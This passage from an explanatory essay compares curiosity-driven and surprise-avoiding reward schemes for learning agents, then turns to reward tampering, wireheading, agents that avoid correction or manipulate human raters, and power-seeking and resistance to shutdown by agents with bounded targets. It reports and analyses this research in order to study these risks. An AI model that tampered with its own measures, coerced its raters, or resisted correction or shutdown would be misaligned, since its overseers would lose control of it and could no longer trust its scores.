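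Byrnes uses a spider to explain how such a reward could work. Someone who sees a big spider and closes their eyes still does not feel safe, because the bad feeling carries over from seeing the spider to knowing that it is there. In the same way, a person can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country, or about a lie that nobody will discover.

Yoshida and Man's coupling is a simple form of sympathy. Byrnes thinks a very powerful AI with sympathy alone would be disastrous, because it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this, since people who want others to think well of them usually respect those others' wishes, and often come to take pride in doing so even when nobody is watching.

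He worries that an AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or fail to extend it to people. He also worries that human honesty depends on a small chance of getting caught, in which case an AI that could be sure of getting away with anything wouldn't be honest. After arguing both sides, he concludes that some people's honesty doesn't depend on that chance, but that an AI would acquire this kind of honesty only under the right conditions.

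One of Byrnes's ideas brings curiosity back in a smaller role. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding things. This wouldn't help people by itself, but an AI that also had Approval Reward might admire those who explain things clearly and honestly, and come to take pride in being like them. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. He also says the plan is so convoluted that nobody who knew about algorithms but not humans would propose it.

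To build these drives, programmers would have to find the parts of the AI's network that represent human feelings and label them so that the reward function could use them. The AI would also have to use those concepts when it thought about people, perhaps with the help of programs that detect faces and speech, and its thoughts about people's feelings would have to produce reward. Byrnes has not tested the plan, and he says that researchers lack a full model of human emotions. The plan would also need a lot of human data, because the AI would watch many videos of people to develop sympathy and talk with real people to learn what they approve of.

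## Seeking surprise or avoiding it: which produces useful behaviour

Supporters of curiosity and of homeostasis both say their approach produces skill without giving an agent a task, yet the rewards they use can be opposites. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), the two rewards differ only in sign. A surprise-avoiding agent, such as one trained with SMiRL, gets log p, where p is the probability of its latest observation, and a surprise-seeking agent gets −log p. Both rewards have produced agents that play some games well, so the results must depend a good deal on the game.

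### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. A network predicted the result of each action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. The agents never received the game's score. The researchers also hid the moment when a game ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score.

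Predicting the next image pixel by pixel worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Predicting a short summary of the image worked better. One summary came from a network with fixed random weights. Another came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had just taken, so it mostly kept the things the agent could affect. Curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% of the Atari games with the random summary and 75% with the trained one.

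Curiosity can lead to a good score, as it did in Breakout, where each brick the agent knocked out made the remaining pattern less familiar. Losing its last life brought back the opening wall, which the agent could already predict, so it had a reason to stay alive. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

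Beating random play is a low bar, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents succeeded elsewhere because game designers lay out levels to lead a curious player onward, so new scenery tends to be where the points are. If so, their success may not extend to places such as hospitals and power stations, which are not laid out this way.

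### The noisy television

Like the fair coin, a television that shows random images never stops rewarding an agent that seeks prediction error, so the agent might watch it forever.

Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, but agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the television did not always trap them. However, these agents had a reward to draw them away from the television, which a purely curious agent would not have.

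Information gain resists the television because it leaves out the noise:

I(θ; S′) = H(S′) − E[H(S′ | θ)]

Here S′ is what the agent will see next and θ is the unknown rules of its world. The first term is the surprise the agent expects, and the second is the surprise that would remain if it knew the rules. For the coin that was either fair or always landed heads, these were 0.81 and 0.5 bits, so the reward is 0.31 bits. For a television with random channels, the two terms are equal once the agent has learned how it works, so the reward is zero.

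But the agent doesn't know the rules, so it has to estimate the second term. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, point out that for a neural network the exact calculation needs a probability distribution over all the network's parameters, before and after each observation the agent might make. They used disagreement among networks instead.

That substitute can fail too, because networks that learn from the same targets tend to end up alike, whether or not they have learned anything true. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found that disagreement among their five networks fell to about one ten-millionth, and their agent had to rely on counts of how often it had tried each action. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) reports problems with other measures under noisy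 exploration. One version of surprise grew without limit, and two versions of a measure based on changes in belief moved in opposite directions.

Learning progress also ignores noise, and it needs no list of hypotheses, which makes it attractive in practice. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases a reward on learning progress and cites evidence that people also monitor their own progress as they explore. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) suggests that an agent rewarded this way needs no separate bonus for novelty, because it can't keep progressing without encountering things its model doesn't yet cover. But seven years after the maze experiment, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still describes exploring well near a noisy television as an open problem.

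### The dark room

An agent that avoids surprise has the opposite weakness, since it can settle in an empty room, where little would surprise it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses this against the theory that living things act to reduce surprise, and concludes that life involves more than that.

This happens in simulations. Hugessen and colleagues put a surprise-avoiding agent in a maze where nothing moved, and it learned to stand still.

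Defenders of the theory reply that a living body can't stay in the room for long. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that an event is surprising only relative to an agent's model of the world, and that an animal's model includes expectations set by natural selection, such as not being dehydrated. Suppose an animal expects to be well fed 99% of the time. Its reward at each moment is ln 0.99, or −0.01, when it is well fed and ln 0.01, or −4.6, when it is starving. The dark room is pleasant until the animal gets hungry, and then staying there brings a much lower reward. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers Godfrey-Smith similarly, and adds that what counts as surprising has to be worked out for each species and individual. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat, for example,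 might feel at home in the dark.

This answer works well for animals, but their expectation of being fed is itself a set point, and evolution had to supply it. A machine that learns all its expectations from its own history has no such protection. If it runs low on energy slowly enough, it will learn to expect low energy.

The other reply is that many worlds, such as Tetris, have no dark room. But this makes the method's success depend on the world, and it assumes that the agent can't look away.

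### Adding preferences to information

The reply about bodies comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. It also offers a formula for combining the two aims. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is

G = −E[log p(o | C)] − (information about the present situation) − (information about how the world works)

where p(o | C) is the probability that the agent's preferences C give to an observation o. The theory treats a preferred outcome as one the agent expects, so the first term is the surprise of not getting what it wants. The other two are expected information gains, and the minus signs mean that the agent seeks them.

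Suppose an animal's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. The surprise of being fed is then 0.15 bits, and that of being hungry is 3.32 bits. A familiar bush has berries 80% of the time, so the expected surprise of a visit is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32, or about 0.79 bits. The visit gives the animal no new information, so G is also 0.79. A new bush has berries either always or never, with equal chances. The expected surprise of a visit there is 1.74 bits, but the visit reveals which kind of bush it is, and this 1 bit of information reduces G to 0.74. The animal therefore tries the new bush first. If it finds berries, it keeps going back, and if not, it returns to the familiar one.

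With stronger preferences, 0.99 and 0.01, the familiar bush scores about 1.34 and the new one 2.33, so the animal doesn't explore. An agent with no preferences is purely curious, because the first term is then the same for every plan. The formula elegantly joins curiosity to homeostasis, and it rules out the dark room for any agent that wants to eat. However, the designer must still specify what the agent wants and how strongly, since the strength of the preferences determines how much a bit of information is worth.

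### Watching the goat or fencing it in

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted an agent that would gather information to control its surroundings. They give the example of a goat that often wanders out of the agent's sight. If the goat spends equal time in each of eight fields, an agent that doesn't know where it is has 3 bits of uncertainty about its location.

| What the agent does | Variety in what it sees (bits) | Its uncertainty about the goat now (bits) | Variety in its beliefs over time (bits) |
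|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in a dark room | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Follows the goat | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fences the goat in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an environment with a moving goat, an agent rewarded for seeing nothing new can hide. An agent rewarded for knowing where the goat is can follow it around. An agent rewarded for keeping its beliefs the same over time has to find the goat and then stop it from moving. Rhinehart and colleagues based their reward on this third objective. The agent needs a model that tracks things it can't currently see, because otherwise it could forget the goat. The researchers trained that model using a second, curiosity-driven policy that sought out whatever the model predicted badly.

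They tested the idea in a world with an empty room and a busy room, where coloured particles moved about until the agent tagged them. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for information about the particles' positions found them and watched them. The agent with the new reward found the particles and stopped them. It also shot approaching monsters in a Doom scenario and caught a bouncing box in a three-dimensional room. None of these environments provided a task reward. The comparison used three training runs per method.

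Their best reward adds a bonus for being uncertain, to encourage exploration. In the goat example this bonus would offset everything the hiding agent loses, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the agents went out and took control. Another version, which added a reward for information gain, produced an agent that trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. The researchers suspect the agent was leaving itself something to learn.

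They also warn that, without safeguards, such an agent might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable, as in the earlier example of the person locked in a room.

### A homeostatic term that rewards familiarity

An earlier combination appears in Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*. Their reward is

r = ‖s′ − f‖ − α‖s′ − k‖

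where s′ is the agent's next position, and f and k are two networks' predictions of it. The second network also knows what the agent will do after it arrives, which helps only in places where the agent has settled habits. The reward therefore favours places that are familiar but still hard to predict, and α determines how much familiarity matters. Despite the paper's title, nothing in the agent has a target value, so this isn't homeostasis in the usual sense.

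The agent explored three rooms connected by doors. With a high α, it spent more time near the doors, where movement is hardest to predict, and learned a more accurate model. Its lowest error was 0.87, at the highest α tested. An agent that moved at random had a lower error, 0.67. Magrans de Abril and Kanai call that comparison unfair because each episode began at a random place, so the random agent could cover the whole map without travelling far. When every episode began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than the other agents. This result supports curiosity in general more than it supports the added term.

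### Choosing a direction by results

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Before each episode an algorithm picks one of the two rewards, mostly the one that has scored better so far, with some extra trials for the one it has tried less. The score after each episode is

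f = |H − H(random)| / H(random)

where H measures how varied the agent's states were and H(random) is the same figure for an agent that acts at random. If a random agent's figure is 10, avoiding surprise brings it down to 6 and seeking surprise raises it to 12, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the algorithm settles on avoiding surprise. The idea is that an agent must be in control of something if its experience differs greatly from the results of random action.

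The switching agent learned to seek surprise in a maze, where it found the exit, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived. In a game called *Butterflies*, the agent can catch insects that fly about at random, and each catch makes the world more predictable. On a large map, the agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small map, it could change the variety of its states about as much by dodging butterflies as by catching them, and it learned to dodge. The score measures how much the agent changes that variety but does not measure whether the change is useful.

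The researchers also tried simplified Atari games that they hadn't chosen for their level of randomness. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, the agent did about as well as one trained on the game's score. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, even good players saw about as much variety as random ones, so controlling variety was no guide to playing well.

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching keeps changing the agent's objective while it learns. They propose a single reward, PRIME, which is information gain minus a penalty for noise. With the penalty weighted at 0.5, as in their experiments, the uncertain coin from earlier scores 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06, a coin that always lands heads scores 0, and a coin known to be fair scores −0.5. An agent with this reward would investigate the uncertain coin first, then avoid the fair one. In theory, it seeks surprise until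 it has learned what it can, then avoids the surprise that remains.

They ran it 15 times each on small versions of the maze and *Butterflies*. The maze figures show the highest percentage of any 20 consecutive episodes in which the agent reached the exit.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best share of maze episodes that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
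| Disagreement among networks | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze, and the agent that sought disagreement did worse than random with the butterflies. PRIME succeeded at both tasks, but so did random network distillation, an ordinary curiosity bonus from 2018. PRIME's success with the butterflies is also weak evidence for its theory, because it was seeking novelty. The designers had included the number of butterflies left in its counts, so every catch led to situations it had never counted before.

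In the maze, all the agents without a task reward eventually stopped going to the exit. PRIME's share fell to 0.04, since an agent learns nothing more by going back to a known exit.

### Which worlds favour which aim

Avoiding surprise works best in busy environments that the agent can calm, such as Tetris or a large field of butterflies, while seeking surprise works best in quiet ones where the useful things are hidden, such as a maze or the later levels of Mario. If much of the noise can be neither learned nor controlled, rewarding prediction error is a poor choice, and rewarding information gain or learning progress is safer. Neither seeking nor avoiding surprise is much use in games like Space Invaders, where playing well hardly changes how varied the agent's experience is.

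Houses and hospitals contain both hidden things and moving things, which is a reason to combine seeking surprise with avoiding it. So far, such combinations have worked mainly in small grids and simple games.

Nearly all of these experiments use the aim as a reward, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it would work as a meta-objective. The bandit experiment is a partial exception because its score is used to choose between reward functions, but there are only two, and the score measures neither knowledge nor stability. The two classic failures would probably also occur with a meta-objective. If the outer loop scored lifetimes by total prediction error, it would favour reward functions that send agents to the television, and if it scored them by lack of surprise, it would favour those that send agents to the dark room.

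### Scoring whole lifetimes

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, used such measures to score behaviour after the fact, which is closer to what a judge does. They recorded about 2.1 billion steps by agents in three Atari games and Minecraft. Some agents had learned from the task reward, some from curiosity and some from both, while others acted at random or did nothing. The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so they could count how often each agent saw each image and track what followed.

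They then scored each agent's whole lifetime on three measures. Input entropy is how varied the images were, information gain is how much one can learn from the record about which images follow which actions, and empowerment here is how much the agent's actions affected what it saw next. They compared these scores with the task reward and with the agent's similarity to human players, measured as the number of distinct images both had seen divided by the number either had seen.

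| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Same, with a second way of measuring similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |

On the main measure of similarity, input entropy and information gain tracked human play more closely than the task reward did, but empowerment did not. On the second measure, which also accounts for how often each image appeared, all three tracked it more closely than the task reward. This suggests that people playing a game do much besides score points, and it is encouraging for anyone hoping to get human-like behaviour without human data.

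The result is less solid than the table suggests. It rests on only 26 combinations of agent and game. In Minecraft alone, the task reward tracked human similarity better than any of the three measures, with a correlation of 0.96. The result also depends on how information gain is calculated, since its correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36 when the researchers counted every repetition of an event as new evidence.

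A correlation found among unselected agents may also disappear once an outer loop starts selecting agents. In Minecraft, the agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy and information gain, because swinging the camera around produces many different images. An outer loop that used either measure would have ranked the random agent above every learning agent.

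## Whether an agent would tamper with the measure that judges it

An agent tampers when it changes the measurement but leaves the thing measured as it was. For example, it might get a high score by taping pictures over its camera lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The random agent in Minecraft got its high score without tampering. The boat in Coast Runners didn't tamper either, since it left the score counter alone and collected points that the game really does award.

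Animals also tamper with their own reward. When researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats stimulate them with a button, the rats became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep. Such tampering is therefore often called wireheading.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their delusion box is an imaginary device that sits between an agent and its world. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which can rewrite the world's output before the agent observes it. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that predict the world as AIXI does but have different aims.

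A reward-seeking agent observes its reward along with everything else, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability P to the box existing, and would earn an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world with no box. So the agent will use the box by the time that

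P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that already earns a reward r̄ of 0.5 will switch only if its confidence P is above two thirds. If r̄ is 0.9, P has to be above about 91%.

A goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the box needs 3 steps to display the observations that count as success, and real success takes 10. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using the box is worth P/8 and pursuing real success is worth 1/1,024. The agent therefore uses the box if P is greater than 1/128.

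A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will make mistakes in a complicated world, but it can avoid them by having the box show it the same image forever. It then no longer sees the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent alters only its reward and can still see. A surprise-avoiding agent, such as one trained with SMiRL, would presumably use the box in the same way, to make its observations as predictable as those in a dark room.

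The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible, and images generated by its own program help little with that. Suppose it has 16 equally likely hypotheses, and the box exists in 8 of them. Trying the box can rule out the other 8, a gain of 1 bit. After that, the agent's program would produce the same images in all the remaining worlds, so the agent has to observe the real world to gain the other 3 bits. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and that it may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine.

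Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau openly call them "statements" and "arguments". Their argument about the knowledge seeker strictly applies only to an ideal version that already knows how its world works when it plans, but they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

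Hibbard also objects that the knowledge seeker aims only to know as much as possible at one fixed distance in the future, while most designers want an agent for some other purpose.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument holds only if the box cannot produce random observations and the agent cannot predict its environment. The first condition is needed because Ring and Orseau's agent seeks surprise, so a box that could generate random images would attract it like a noisy television. An agent that sought information gain seems safer here too.

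### Aims that refer to the world

Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for many aims. He proposed that an agent learn a model of its world and calculate its success from that model, not from its latest observations. For example, he cares about his dogs, and when they are out of sight he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is not evidence about his own.

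Hibbard tested the idea on paper in a world with three on-off variables that change in a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and succeeds when it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then miss the disruptions and guess less accurately. If the pattern were never disrupted, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to look, so it would lose this reason not to overwrite its observations.

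This is a sensible way to define an aim, but Hibbard supports it with two small examples and no general proof. The designer must also describe the aim before the agent has learned its model. An aim such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the learned model represents John Smith and his health.

### Forced feedback and false readings

When human feedback is the measure, an agent can also tamper with it by interfering with the people who give it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an AI that gets positive feedback by kidnapping its raters' families. An agent could also manipulate people much more gently, for example by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Silver and Sutton's scheme is vulnerable to both because it makes user feedback the top-level goal.

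Everitt and colleagues built a small grid world to study such cases. The agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reward-seeking agent does best by setting both rewards to 1 and collecting everything.

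One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function to give more reward. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if no correction will come has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

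A homeostatic agent can tamper in more places. Suppose a robot's battery is at 20% and its set point is 80%. The robot can remove the gap by charging the battery, by jamming the sensor so that it reads 80%, or by lowering the set point to 20%. The added action that set all needs to zero gave Metoyer's agents a similar shortcut.

Whether the robot would jam the sensor depends on what its aim refers to. If the aim is a reading of 80%, jamming the sensor works as well as charging and is probably quicker. If the aim is a battery that actually holds 80%, a jammed sensor only makes it harder to know when to charge. The set point works like the reward function in the grid world. A robot that judges future outcomes by whatever set point it has at the time would gain by lowering it. A robot that judges them by its present set point would not, but it might also stop an engineer from changing the set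 point. That possibility weakens Pihlakas's claim that homeostatic agents are easy to correct.

Having a physical body limits how far a robot can deceive itself, because a robot with a jammed sensor still stops when its battery is flat. But this may not prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, in a world that can alter its code, behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. It uses the box to set its reward to the maximum, then protects the machinery that keeps it there. A robot could likewise fake its temperature reading and keep charging its battery.

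### Reward as evidence

Designers use rewards and feedback because aims that refer to the world are often hard to write down. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the convenience of a reward without the incentive to tamper. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which measures how good each state of the world is.

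This is not enough by itself. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. That report would seem to prove that losing is good, so the program expects a value of 1 from this plan and chooses it over playing properly. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that learn from human behaviour are vulnerable in the same way, since they could alter the evidence to suggest that people want something easy.

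They therefore restrict the agent to actions that pass a test. For every state s that an action might lead to, and every reward r, the action must satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

where B is the probability that the agent will observe the reward, and C is the probability that the state really deserves it, given what the agent believes about the utility function. With a fixed sensor, the chess program is certain to observe a 1 after losing, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves a 1. The action fails the test. With an honest sensor, losing passes, and its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3. The program now prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent values an action by the states it leads to, and can't gain by altering the evidence.

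The proof requires that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working and that at least one available action passes the test. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately causes it. The test doesn't exclude every broken sensor. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because the agent expects a 0 there anyway.

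In a test with 20 states, a reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only honest states to choose from. This result covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to give a realistic agent beliefs that agree in the required way.

### Tampering that no agent intends

These remedies all target an agent's goals. But if the measure is a meta-objective, the outer loop can select reward functions that exploit it even if the agent learning in the inner loop has no information about it.

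Suppose a designer scores robots by how close their battery readings stay to 80%. One candidate reward function favours rubbing against door frames, which shakes a wire loose and leaves the reading stuck at 80%. The robot knows nothing about its battery. But other robots' readings stray from the target by 10 points on average, while this one's never moves, so the outer loop keeps its reward function. Everitt and Hutter's assumption that sensors go wrong only when an agent tampers with them deliberately is reasonable for one agent, but much less so for a search through thousands of reward functions that keeps whichever accidents score well.

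*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experimental evidence of something similar in learners that could improve their scores by changing the source of their data. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
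|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, so an agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect and get −0.5 each time. If it always cooperated, it would get 0. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the long-term benefit of cooperating, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. Although each agent still learned only from its current reward, large populations often ended up cooperating.

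Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learns to predict which articles its users will click on. Showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. A service can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, so the problem would not have shown up with weak learners.

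As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service. Their outer loop selected trained networks and learning rates, not reward functions, so the experiments are only an analogy for a learned reward. But the analogy is close, because selecting reward functions can also shape behaviour that the agent has no reason of its own to adopt.

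An outer judge does have one advantage, because it can be out of the agent's reach. A designer could check the robots' batteries with a separate meter after each lifetime. An agent that fed itself invented images might raise a score based on its own records, but it would do badly if the designer tested its predictions against observations it could not alter. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't show that a score is safe from tampering, because it concerns an agent that seeks knowledge, not a judge that measures it. Human raters are harder to keep out of reach, since an agent that serves people has to interact with them.

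### Motives that fit the reward too well or too badly

Byrnes describes tampering as an extreme case of a wider problem he calls over-sculpting. He expects a powerful AI to have one learning process for facts and another for desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person knows but not what they want. Trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. As an agent keeps learning desires in this second way, they match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors. This leads to agents that force feedback or seize control of their own reward.

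One way to prevent tampering is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point. A robot that has come to like charging its battery, and has never tried jamming the sensor, might then keep charging. But Byrnes thinks desires left under-sculpted in this way bring other dangers. What the agent ends up wanting may depend on the order in which it learned things. Its desires may also rest on vague concepts, such as "human flourishing", that it extends to new situations in ways people would find appalling.

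Stopping early might not avoid the bad desires. An AI could learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed when they catch it. Byrnes therefore prefers to block particular updates. He thinks human compassion works this way. People learn it from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when they could hurt someone far away without consequences. For example, he would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know.

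One commenter doubts that innate instincts matter so much. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer but did not object, and the commenter thinks people extended their compassion largely through culture and argument. An AI might learn to extend its compassion the same way, and current language models can already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases. In his essay, Byrnes answers a similar objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction, so cases that seem strange to us may be familiar to a language model.

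The outer loop fits a learned reward function more and more closely to the meta-objective, so the choice between over- and under-sculpting applies here too. A designer can stop the search before it finds the reward function that favours door frames, but the reward function they have at that point may work only in the rooms where they tested it.

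## Whether a bounded target limits the harm an agent does

A robot that never tampers with its battery sensor could still cause harm to keep its battery charged. Pihlakas and other defenders of homeostasis argue that an agent with an achievable target has no motive to take extreme actions, because it can stop once it reaches the target. Critics reply that the agent also has to stay at the target, and that if it must do so forever with near certainty, it benefits from controlling anything that might push it away.

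### A room at 20 degrees

Suppose an agent's only aim is to keep a room at 20 degrees. It scores 1 for each day it succeeds and 0 for each day it fails, and an ordinary heater succeeds on 99% of days. The aim is bounded because the daily score can't go above 1. But a back-up generator would raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the expected daily score. The agent might also gain from sealing the windows, hoarding fuel and stopping anyone who could switch it off. These gains are tiny, but the agent still has reason to pursue them because nothing else counts in its score.

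The gains are much larger if a single failure spoils the result. With the heater alone, the chance of a whole year without a failure is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. With the generator it is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Further precautions that raised the daily chance of success to 0.9999 would raise the chance for the year to 96%, but the chance for a century would be only 2.6%. The longer the agent must go without a failure, the more it gains from extra control.

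### Agents that settle for enough

One response is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes one that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected total is 9, which meets the target. An agent that maximised a utility with a ceiling would instead keep recounting its paperclips to be surer of having enough. The agent in the heated room behaves like this maximiser.

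Armstrong doubts that a satisficer would remain one. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer could reach its target by becoming a maximiser or building one, assuming this takes few resources and nobody penalises the attempt. Even then, becoming a maximiser is only one acceptable plan, and a satisficer has no particular reason to prefer it to an easier one.

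Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make a more general argument about agents that keep their options open. In a small example, an agent can take a single outcome or choose from a pair of others. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser chooses the pair in the four assignments where the pair contains the best outcome. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It always ends up with one of the pair in two assignments and does so half the time in the other four, so it never favours the single outcome.

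Being switched off is like the single outcome, because an agent that stays on can still bring about many others. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for maximisers, satisficers and even agents that pick the worst outcome. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the same results at greater length and allows an outcome to be a state of the world, a whole history or a physical object.

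The proof assumes that changing an agent's target changes its choices, and that the larger set of outcomes contains a counterpart for each one in the smaller set. It also counts over all the ways of assigning values to outcomes, so it doesn't show that an agent with one particular aim, such as keeping a room warm, will resist being switched off. An agent choosing at random would pick one of the pair two times in three, which is exactly the satisficer's average, so "seek" is a strong word for what the satisficer does. Still, the result undermines the idea that a modest target is enough to make an agent indifferent to power.

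### Making the target easier to hold

Defenders can accept a broad range instead of an exact temperature. Suppose the room's temperature follows a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. It is within half a degree of the target only 38% of the time, but within three degrees 99.7% of the time. With the wider range, perfect control would raise the agent's chance of success at any moment by only 0.3 percentage points, so the agent has less motive for control, but still has some. Accepting a range is consistent with homeostasis, since bodies also tolerate a range of conditions.

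Limiting the time horizon also helps. An agent that cares only about today's temperature has no reason to secure fuel for the next century. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that planning far ahead is often counterproductive because people may change the agent's set points. But he notes that an aim can be bounded at any one time and unbounded over a lifetime, as when someone has had enough novelty for today and wants more tomorrow. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem holds only if the agent discounts the future to some degree, which gives later outcomes gradually less weight. A fixed cut-off would have to be added to homeostasis, and it would make the agent worse at jobs that need preparation.

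Homeostasis, as Pihlakas describes it, includes balancing many aims. If the agent must also keep its spending near a target, buying a generator could lower its score by more than the extra certainty would raise it. But this protects only what the aims cover. If none of them concerns the neighbours, taking their fuel leaves the score unchanged. Each new aim also gives the agent one more thing to make certain of.

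A penalty for effort is a separate addition to the bounded target. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 from its score for installing the generator. It won't install it for a gain of 0.009 on one day, but it will if the generator raises its chance of a perfect year from 2.6% to 69%. The designer also has to measure effort properly, because an agent penalized only for its own work could build a second machine to do the rest.

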